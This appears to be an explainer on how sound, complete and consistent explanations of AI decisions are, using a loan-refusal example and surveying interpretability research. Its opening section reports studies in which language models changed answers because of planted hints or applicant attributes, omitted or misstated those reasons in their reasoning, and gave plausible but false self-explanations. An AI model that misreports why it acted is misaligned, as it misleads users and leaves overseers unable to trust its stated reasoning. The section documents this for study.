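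Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, for example, and another claimed that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the one suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The score was then:

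faithfulness = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. Models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

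These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the Anthropic study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The scoring method also matters. A second procedure, which looked for key phrases before consulting a panel of language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same answers. The experiments show that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but they do not give a reliable figure for how often.

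Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are the part users usually read. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with 93% and 0%. In a follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer had an acknowledgement only in the chain of thought, and 11.8% had none. If a lender used such a model and sent applicants only its final answer, they might not see the true reason for a refusal even though the lender had it on file.

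*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on realistic decisions, including 2,500 synthetic loan applications, instead of using artificial hints such as the one about a Stanford professor. Software proposed attributes that might matter, wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute, and recorded when the decision changed. It then checked whether the model had cited that attribute as a reason.

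Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion rather than a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Given two applications with identical finances, it called the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern in one but said good credit outweighed it in the other. Five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender, though by less than 3 points. The effects are small, and the software's rewrites may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute. But applicants could not have discovered these effects by reading the explanation.

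Checking only whether an explanation mentions an attribute is a lenient test of soundness. Arcuschin and colleagues counted an attribute as cited even if the model described it as "not a factor". A model that was influenced by ethnicity but wrote that ethnicity was irrelevant would therefore pass, although its explanation would be more misleading than one that left ethnicity out.

Planted hints and altered attributes are designed to catch omissions, so they say little about how much of the stated reasoning is true. The guessing test that Mayne and colleagues ran measures what a reader gains from an explanation instead:

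gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If guessers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that an outside observer cannot work out from the answer.

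Mayne and colleagues also examined which features were involved when an explanation misled every guesser. In an income-prediction task, changing the person's education made this about 1.4 times as likely, while changing their sex or race made no difference. They conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the important features, rather than hiding a social bias. This is compatible with Arcuschin and colleagues' results, because a bias that changes a few percent of decisions would hardly show up in a test of overall predictability.

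Some explanations still failed badly. In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to carry on, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the explanation was not true of the model, though it was plausible and even principled.

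### What unsound explanations do to people

An unsound explanation can do harm even when the model's output is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people worked with an AI adviser on a task that involved recognising architectural styles. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people picked up the faulty reasoning. They performed worse with the AI, and they still had a poorer understanding of how to do the task after it was removed. A lender that gives the wrong reason for a correct refusal could similarly leave P with a false idea of how lending works.

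We also cannot rely on people to notice when an explanation is false. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations of whether a news claim was true changed people's minds more often than honest ones did. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading AI explanations made 111 medical students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation. Both studies concern explanations of facts about the world rather than of a model, so they are only indirect evidence about P's letter, but they suggest that a false explanation can do more harm than a true one does good.

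Baer and colleagues directly tested explanations of a model's decisions at four levels of soundness. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band marked the stretch that supposedly determined the class. Depending on the group, the band overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants had to predict the AI's decision on 20 new lines.

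| Overlap with the true stretch | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations were close to useless at 70% overlap, and reducing the overlap further made little difference. The difference between 85% and 100% overlap was too uncertain to support a conclusion. These thresholds can't be applied to loans, because the task was artificial and every error was a sideways shift of the band. But the results do show that a method can score well above zero on soundness and still teach people almost nothing. Even when the explanations were perfectly sound, with the band always in the right place, only 14 of 51 participants could say afterwards what the AI had been looking for.

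## Completeness, or how much of the model the explanation covers

The letter that gave low income as the reason for P's refusal accounts for only three of the seven points P missed, so it is incomplete. How incomplete depends on what it ought to cover, which could be the whole model, every refusal or only P's own score. Researchers use "completeness" for all three, and also for a property of the working parts of neural networks. An explanation can be complete in one sense and incomplete in another. P's attribution accounts for every point of P's score, but nobody could use it to work out another applicant's result.

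### Describing the whole system

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines completeness as the extent to which an explanation describes all of the underlying system. The term comes from formal logic, where a set of rules is sound if it produces only true statements and complete if it can produce every true statement. The paper summarizes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". An explanation loses some completeness when it describes only part of the model's reasoning, and some soundness when it uses a simpler model to explain the original.

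By this definition, the four weights and the threshold are a complete explanation of the loan model. P could still ask where the weights came from, or why the lender set the threshold at 4. Korman and Khemlani point out in *How people detect incomplete explanations* that anyone can extend a causal explanation, and they cite the philosopher Carl Hempel, who for this reason thought the idea of a complete explanation "self-defeating". So the definition works only once somebody has said where the system ends. A designer can then list the kinds of information that describe the system, such as the inputs, the procedure and the confidence of each output, and count how many the explanation includes.

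### Applying to other cases

Sokol and Flach use the word for how well an explanation carries over to cases other than the one that prompted it. Sokol and Flach suggest a simple ratio:

coverage = cases to which the explanation applies ÷ all cases

The condition "low income" applies to 50% of the lender's applicants, and "low income and blemished history" to 15%. If the explanation is meant to account for refusals, the share of refused cases that a condition covers is more useful, so the table uses that measure.

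| Explanation of the refusals | Refused profiles covered | Refused applicants covered | Share of the applicants it covers whom the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses everyone | 7 of 7 | 100% | 19% |
| Low income | 6 of 7 | 98% | 37% |
| Low income and blemished history | 4 of 7 | 80% | 100% |
| Three rules together | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% |

Claiming that the model refuses everyone gives full coverage, so a coverage figure means little without a soundness figure beside it. "Low income" is a loose condition, so it covers every refused profile except Q's, but it also covers many people whom the model approves. Adding "blemished history" makes the rule exactly true, but the rule then misses the low-income applicants whose only other problem is their open loans.

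Three rules cover every refusal without error:

- low income and blemished history
- low income and many open loans
- blemished history, many open loans and under 25.

The rules contain seven conditions in total, but they do not explain any approvals. Explaining those would take four more rules with another eight conditions. The printed weights and threshold cover both outcomes in five numbers, though the reader has to do the addition.

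Singh and colleagues apply completeness to the method rather than to a single explanation. They call a method complete if it can give an explanation for the model's output on any input. As with soundness, they provide at least one metric for each form of explanation. Suppose the lender's software looks for counterfactuals that change only one feature. It will find one for six of the seven refused profiles but fail for the applicant with no points, because even a high income would bring that person only to 3. An attribution method produces numbers for every applicant, so it passes a test of whether an explanation exists, even if those numbers are wrong.

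Sokol and Flach write that basic counterfactuals put completeness before soundness, because each one is specific to a single data point. Kommiya Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, say the reverse about counterfactual methods. Both sources take completeness to mean how well an explanation generalises to other cases. By that definition, being specific to one data point is a reason to call an explanation incomplete, so Sokol and Flach's reason supports Kommiya Mothilal and Tan's claim, which is the correct one.

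P's counterfactual shows why, because it is exactly true of P but covers no one else. A high income would also have been enough for four of the other six refused profiles, but P could not learn that from the counterfactual.

### Adding up to the output

For attributions, completeness usually means that the numbers add up. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) states this as an axiom:

sum of the attributions = output for this case − output for the baseline

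The baseline is the input used for comparison, such as an all-black image for a model that classifies pictures. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that completeness is also called efficiency, a term from the theory of cost-sharing, where the contributions must add up to the total cost.

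SHAP satisfies the axiom with an average as its baseline. P's four attributions sum to −4.5, which is P's score of 1 minus the average score of 5.5.

If two applicants differ in one feature and get different scores, the axiom requires an attribution that compares one with the other to assign the whole difference to that feature. But many sets of numbers satisfy the axiom, including false ones. Assigning −4.5 to age and zero to the other features would also give the correct total. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise describes its own exact breakdown of a network's output as "an accounting identity" that does not test faithfulness.

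Even honest attributions that add up can differ a great deal, depending on the baseline and on which output they explain. All of these are complete for P:

| What the attribution explains | Income | Credit history | Open loans | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's score, compared with the average applicant's | −1.5 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| P's score, compared with a perfect applicant's | −3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −7 |
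| P's chance of approval, compared with the average applicant's (percentage points) | −38 | −22 | −22 | +1 | −81 |

The last row applies SHAP to the decision instead of the score. The average applicant has an 81% chance of approval and P has none, so the attributions must add up to a loss of 81 percentage points. Income now comes first by a wide margin, because a low income rules out most of the ways to reach the threshold. P asked about the decision, so this row arguably answers the question better than the first, but the axiom gives no reason to prefer it.

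Attributions that add up to the model's output, measured from a baseline, do not necessarily show what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for sufficiently rich classes of model, methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can leave a user no better than random guessing at working out how to change a decision. A method is linear in this sense if, where features do not interact, each one gets the attribution it would get on its own.

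Kommiya Mothilal and Tan found something similar in practice. They asked whether the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest were necessary (changing them would change the output) and sufficient (keeping them would keep the output whatever else changed). On data about incomes and German credit applicants, they found more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. Similarly, P's score attribution ranks open loans first, but clearing them would not have got P approved.

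### Behaving like the network when both lose the same parts

A list of every parameter in a large neural network would be complete but useless as an explanation. Some researchers instead look for a circuit, a small set of the network's components that performs one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to finish a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which are components that carry information between words, and sorted the heads into seven classes by role. They then tested the circuit in three ways.

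- Faithfulness: on its own, the circuit should perform the task as the whole network does.
- Completeness: the circuit and the network should still behave alike after the researcher removes the same parts from both.
- Minimality: the circuit should contain no parts that it could do without.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, write the completeness test as a formula. For any set of parts K taken from the circuit:

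incompleteness = difference in output between the circuit without K and the whole network without K

Damaging an explanation exposes backups, and we can test P's explanation the same way. Low income and a blemished history guarantee the refusal, so that explanation passes the equivalent of the faithfulness test. Now suppose P's credit history becomes clean. One of the explanation's two conditions no longer holds, so it gives no reason to expect a refusal. The model still refuses P because of the open loans, which shows that the explanation left something out.

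P's refusal requires a low income and either a blemished history or many open loans, which Chen and colleagues would describe as an AND combined with an OR. They attribute most incompleteness to ORs. A circuit needs only one of two parallel routes to be faithful, so a method that also minimizes the circuit's size will discard the other. Most methods disrupt parts of a working network and check whether the output changes, which tends to miss routes that can replace each other. Starting from a disrupted network and restoring parts finds these routes but misses some of the ANDs. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two searches, which also lets them distinguish the kinds of connection.

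Wang and colleagues reported that their three tests supported the circuit but also pointed to gaps in their understanding. The completeness test is hard to carry out in full because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so researchers try a sample, which may miss the subsets that would reveal a gap. Many now use a test that needs less computation, in which they remove the whole circuit from the network and check that the network can no longer do the task. However, an incomplete explanation can pass this test. Taking away P's low income is enough to undo the refusal, so "low income" alone would pass, although it does not guarantee a refusal and leaves out the other two factors. An explanation that passes this test therefore needs a faithfulness test as well.

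More recent work casts doubt on the faithfulness scores themselves. To run a circuit alone, researchers must replace the signals it would normally receive from the rest of the network, for example with zeros, averages or signals recorded on another prompt. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found in language models for four tasks. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, as is usual, the circuit with the better standard score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

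In most of these mistakes, the preferred circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Replacing the signals with zeros did far more damage in a separate experiment on a task comparing years. It raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the preferred circuit was about 26 points worse on average. Geng and colleagues also restored some of the original signals in 100 wrongly ranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. This is good evidence that the replacements contributed to the errors. However, their measure of which circuit was better also relied on replaced signals, so it is not a fully independent standard.

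Published circuits vary widely in how closely they match the full model's behavior. Geng and colleagues found that Wang's circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts, but a published circuit for completing Python documentation did so on only 34%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the task, and that a good average can hide failures on individual inputs.

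*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* applied Wang's criteria to how a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept only about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, while an enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact model. A circuit that outperforms its model may well include every component that helps, but it presumably omits some that reduce performance, and a full account of the model's behaviour would need those too. The paper also acknowledges that a set this large is hardly a sparse circuit.

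*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which develops ways of finding circuits with mathematical guarantees, distinguishes four strengths of minimality. The usual check removes one component at a time and confirms that the circuit breaks each time. The paper points out that a circuit can pass this check without being the smallest possible, because it may still work if several components are removed together.

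### Whether completeness matters more than soundness

Few experiments have varied completeness and soundness separately. The best known is the 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, who expected people to do best with moderate amounts of both.

They recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, and built a working music recommender. Each participant named five artists. The system found the 15 most similar listeners among about 200,000 users of the website Last.fm, took 20 more artists from their listening habits, and used 100 decision trees to predict which songs by those artists the participant would like. A decision tree is a series of questions about features, here a song's tempo, loudness and other properties. Participants heard up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and after each one said why they thought the system had chosen it.

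The researchers divided them into four groups. Everyone received a full list of the features the system could use, but the other explanations differed.

| Group | Reasons given for each song | Similar listeners shown | System's confidence | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Examples of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
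| High soundness, low completeness | Examples of the real trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A one-question tree fitted to imitate the 100 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's mental model, or understanding of how the system worked, by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. The group with high soundness and high completeness had three of the top four scores, including 8.4, presumably the highest, and only its members correctly described how the system chose songs. The group with low soundness and high completeness had the second-highest average. The medium group mostly scored near the bottom, and the scores of the group with high soundness but low completeness were also among the worst.

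Detailed but narrow explanations seem to have absorbed people's attention. Participants who saw the real trees looked at the explanation of the whole process about half as often as those who saw the one-question tree (0.8 times on average, against 1.4). They also expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail roughly twice as often as everyone else.

The researchers also asked whether the effort had been worthwhile, and subtracted ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from the answers. Both high-completeness groups scored higher on this measure than the other two. The group with low soundness and high completeness scored more than three times as high as either of the groups with less complete explanations. But this group also gave the three lowest ratings for trust, which the researchers measured by asking whether the explanations were accurate and included everything important.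 One member could not see why loudness kept appearing in the explanation and energy never did. Participants whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness generally gave the highest trust ratings.

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. They advised designers to reduce soundness before completeness if users find full explanations too much trouble. Sokol and Flach repeat this advice but note that others think the choice depends on the application.

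The evidence that completeness matters more than soundness is thin. Three groups had four members and one had five, so one unusually attentive person could change a group's average considerably, and the researchers describe the study as qualitative. The comparison between completeness and soundness rests on the eight people in the two groups whose explanations were high on only one of them. The scoring may also have favoured completeness, because participants got credit for describing how the system chose artists and only the high-completeness groups received an overview of that process. Soundness helped too, since the best group differed from the runner-up only in having sounder explanations. A later study by the same researchers found that people understood an email classifier better with fuller and more accurate explanations, but it varied the two together, so it does not show which mattered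 more.

The study casts doubt on the assumption that ordinary people cannot cope with much explanation, but it is a poor reason to give people false explanations, particularly outside entertainment. Someone who gets a misleading reason for a song recommendation can skip the song, but P might spend a year acting on a misleading reason for a refusal.

### What readers add to an explanation

All 17 participants at some point thought the recommender had information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One had read the list of features several times and still asked whether the computer used the lyrics. The list was complete, but participants did not assume that the system used only the features on it.

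People also have trouble telling how complete an explanation is. In the same study, the group given unsound but complete explanations doubted both their soundness and their completeness. Korman and Khemlani found that judgements of completeness depend partly on how the causes fit together. They asked about 50 people in each of two experiments to rate explanations of invented events from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). In the second experiment, chains in which A caused B and B caused C averaged 3.26, while explanations in which A and B each caused C averaged 2.83, although both contained two causal statements. This difference is modest, but it creates a problem for the lender. An accurate account of P's refusal lists separate factors that each subtracted points. A story in which many loans led to missed payments, which led to the refusal, might feel more complete even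 if the lender had made it up.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation does not tell them. They showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation of models that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it conveyed and one about information it did not, and could answer "cannot infer".

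| Explanation | Correct about what it conveyed |
|---|---|
| A map of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| The overall importance of each feature | 68% |
| A counterfactual | 53% |
| The whole model | 50% |

Participants did worse on questions the explanations left open. Even with counterfactuals, which gave the best result, only 39% answered correctly. Many took the features named in a counterfactual to be the most important ones, as P might on reading that a high income would have secured the loan. People who understood more of what the explanations conveyed were no better at recognising their limits. For the importance scores and the whole model, those who wrongly inferred something were more confident than those who realised they could not tell. Each participant answered only one question of each kind per explanation, so the ranking of the four formats partly depends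 on how hard those questions were, but the gap between what people understood and what they wrongly inferred appeared for all four.

The result for the whole model also shows a limit to what completeness in Kulesza's sense can achieve. The models were simple enough that participants could in principle have worked through them by hand, but half the participants were wrong about them even after seeing them in full.

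A lender could add a warning, such as "this applies only to your application", but it cannot list everything the explanation leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second explanation, chosen to prevent the most likely misunderstanding of the first. It suggests pairing a counterfactual with an attribution for the same person. P's letter could then read: "Compared with other applicants, you lost more points for your open loans than for anything else. Paying them off would not have been enough by itself, but a high income would have been." Each sentence corrects something P might wrongly conclude from the other.

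They have not yet tested such pairs on readers, and an earlier experiment with a different pair had mixed results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, had 124 people watch a program play a strategy game. Each person saw either a map of what most influenced the program, bars showing the rewards it predicted, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither. But using both took disproportionate mental effort, and in some situations the people who had both were worse than every other group at predicting what the program would do next.

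## Consistency, or whether explanations agree with one another

Two explanations shown together will help P only if they do not seem to contradict each other. The lender's letter and SHAP's attribution of the score seem to conflict, because only the letter ranks income first. "Consistency" covers at least five kinds of agreement, which differ in what changes from one explanation to the next.

| What changes | What stays the same | Test |
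|---|---|---|
| Only the random numbers the explainer uses | Model and case | Run the explainer several times and measure the variation |
| The case, slightly | Model and explainer | Find the largest change in the explanation for a small change in the case |
| The model, which is retrained or swapped for an equally accurate one | Case and explainer | Compare the top features wherever the models make the same prediction |
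| The explainer | Model and case | Compare the rankings and directions of the features |
| The person | Model and explainer | Look for someone who fits the reason given to another person but got the opposite decision |

Coherence, or agreement with what the explainee already believes, is a separate matter.

### The same case explained twice

An explainer can give different answers on different runs without being wrong. The decision on P's loan application has two minimal sufficient reasons, "low income and blemished history" and "low income and many open loans". If the explainer finds both and picks one at random each time P asks, there is an even chance that the second answer will differ from the first. Each reason has two conditions, one of which they share, so a test of overlap would score them at 50%. Both reasons are true and neither contradicts the other, but P might well suspect the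 lender of making them up.

More often, explanations vary because the explainer estimates them from random samples. LIME works in four steps:

1. Generate random variations of the case.
2. Run the model on each one.
3. Give more weight to the variations closest to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the features to the model's outputs, and present the weights as the explanation.

Suppose LIME used only five cases to explain P's refusal: P's own and four that each change one feature. Only the change to a high income leads to approval, so the fitted sum gives income all the weight. If we then replace the case that has few open loans with one that has both few open loans and a clean history, the model approves it. Because the model still refuses the case with only a clean history, the fitted sum gives open loans as much weight as income. If we had replaced the clean-history case instead,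 credit history would have got that weight and open loans none.

LIME normally uses thousands of variations, which makes this noise much smaller. The noise also depends on what LIME is explaining. If it explained P's score instead of the decision, either set of five cases would give exactly the right points, because the score is a weighted sum.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations vary between runs on a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. Even with 5,000 variations per explanation, LIME's results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than those of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also relies on sampling. Part of the gap may be because KernelSHAP ran the model on about 12 times as many inputs. Patel also replaced people's exact ages with broad bands, using six different schemes. In four of them, LIME's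 weight for age changed no more than it did when Patel reran LIME. Anyone comparing two LIME explanations therefore needs to know how much they would differ by chance.

SHAP can vary because it usually compares the applicant with a sample of other people, called the background. With all applicants as the background, P's contributions are −1.5 for income and −1.4 for credit history. If a background sample of 100 includes 45 people with high incomes instead of 50, income's contribution shrinks to −1.35 and credit history ranks above it. Random samples of 100 would reverse the order of these two features more than a quarter of the time.

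Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on each case, each time with a different background sample of 100 records. For a neural network trained on a large set of borrowers, two runs ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. They also describe an applicant, Alice, whose top three reasons were entirely different from one run to the next. Her case must be unusual, because it comes from a smaller credit dataset on which the leading feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. A test based on the sizes of the contributions detected almost none of this disagreement, because tiny changes can reorder features of nearly equal importance. Explanations could also vary a lot when the model was very confident in its prediction.

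### Similar cases

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measure this with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, a mathematical measure of how fast something can change:

instability at x = the largest value of (change in explanation ÷ change in input) among inputs close to x

If a change in one feature of the loan model counts as a distance of 1, SHAP's attribution of the score has an instability of 3 at every profile, because changing income moves income's contribution by 3 points and leaves the other contributions unchanged. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal, so the measure is mainly useful for comparing methods.

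They searched for the nearby input whose explanation differed most from the original's. In one photograph of a dog, they made changes that a person would hardly notice, and the model's probability for the right breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked completely different. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear model but not of a small neural network, and they were less stable overall than methods based on the model's gradients. Part of LIME's instability may be noise, because its explanations of two similar inputs come from two separate runs, and dividing the difference between them by the small distance between the inputs magnifies it.

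*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on instability for two methods. One is a variant of LIME, and the other is SmoothGrad, which averages the model's slopes over many slightly altered copies of the input:

instability ≤ steepest slope of the model ÷ (2 × standard deviation of the alterations)

Larger alterations therefore give a stronger guarantee of stability, but the explanation describes a wider neighbourhood and may fit the case being explained less well. The guarantee is weaker for a model whose output changes sharply.

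If a model's output changes abruptly between similar cases, an explanation that changes only gradually is false. Suppose Q turns 25 tomorrow. Today the model refuses Q a loan because Q has a blemished history, has many open loans and is under 25. Tomorrow Q will have 4 points, and the model will approve the loan because a high income and being 25 are enough. The two explanations have to differ completely, although Q is only a day older.

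Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this problem themselves and say the answer depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see everything that influenced it, including the unstable parts, while someone studying what it models needs the influences that stay the same across similar cases, and may want explanations even more stable than the model. Q needs the first kind of explanation, so the most useful letter would mention the jump: "You are one point short, and you will get that point when you turn 25." A theorem discussed later shows that stability across similar cases can also conflict with recourse.

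### The same case under another model

Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Even models that always make the same decisions can get different explanations. Suppose the lender changed its points to 6 for a high income, 4 for a clean history, 3 for few open loans and 1 for age, with a threshold of 7. All 16 profiles would get the same decision as before, but P's attribution would now be −3.0 for income, −2.8 for history and −2.7 for open loans, so open loans would drop from first place to third.

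P's counterfactual and both minimal sufficient reasons would stay the same, because they depend only on the decisions. A SHAP attribution of the decision would also stay the same. The lender can therefore avoid this inconsistency by explaining decisions instead of scores.

Two real models rarely agree on every case, so researchers usually compare their explanations only where they make the same prediction. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 neural networks in each of several settings, usually varying only one source of randomness at a time. They measured how many top features the explanations of two networks shared. For tabular data, changing the random starting weights generally reduced this overlap more than changing the order of the training data did. Settings that produced more networks with nearly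 equal accuracy did not necessarily produce more disagreement between their explanations.

Changing the type of model may matter more. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four models based on decision trees and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP explanations on cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of comparisons, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and the linear one. For a set of census records, marital status, relationship and occupation ranked highest for one of the tree models, while education, sex and age ranked highest for the linear model. A fairness auditor might therefore flag the role of sex in the linear model but not in the tree model,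 although both made the same predictions for these people.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Thackshanaramana used one version of SHAP for the tree models and another for the linear model, so some of the disagreement may come from the explainers. When LIME was used for both types of model on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME fitting a linear surrogate to every model, which makes different models look more alike.

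There is other evidence that LIME hides differences between models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 almost equally good models of wine quality from two model families. LIME gave essentially the same top feature for all of them on every test case. According to the paper, this shows an absence of disagreement but does not validate the explanations. LIME can therefore be less consistent than another method between runs but more consistent between models, which is a good reason not to combine the five kinds of consistency into one score.

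When explanations of two models disagree, both may be correct, since each describes a different model. P was refused by one of these models and should get an explanation of that model. The disagreement matters more to someone who wants to use the model to learn what makes people repay loans, because it shows that the answer depends partly on the choice of model.

Later changes to the lender's model also matter to P. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe an applicant who is told to earn 10,000 more and does so, but is still not guaranteed a loan because the lender has since retrained the model. The same could happen to P, whose score would be exactly 4 with a high income. If the lender raised the threshold to 5, the old counterfactual would no longer be true.

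### Different methods on the same case

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

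Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. We can apply them to two of P's attributions, one for the score and one for the decision. For the score, the order is open loans, income, history, age. For the decision, it is income, open loans, history, age, with open loans narrowly ahead of history before rounding. The first four measures use only the top three features.

| Measure | Definition | P's two attributions |
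|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 100% |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 33% |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists and push the same way | 100% |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 33% |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that have the same order in both | 83% |

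The two attributions could count as identical or mostly different, depending on the measure. If we compared only the top feature of each, feature agreement would be zero.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models that made predictions about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that assessed defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several cases, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more about loan applicants, who were described by 20 features instead of 7, and more still about news text, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which ranked regions, had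 a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked pixels had one of 0.001.

Finally, they showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When participants thought a pair disagreed and KernelSHAP was one of the options, they chose it 66.7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. About another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is sound.

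Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two said they would measure fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of 14 people, which is weak evidence about the whole profession. Measuring fidelity was the best of these answers, because it helps determine which explanation is true of the model.

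*XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME and two versions of SHAP on German credit data. The methods showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and the state of the applicant's checking account, but they did not always agree on the direction or size of a feature's effect. The paper treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. This is reasonable if the methods work differently, but methods that share a weakness can make the same mistake.

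*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements are not conflicts, because the methods calculate different quantities. Its protocol first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. P's two attributions would fail the first check, since one explains the score and the other explains the decision. Their rankings can therefore differ without contradicting each other, just as a country can rank first by area and third by population.

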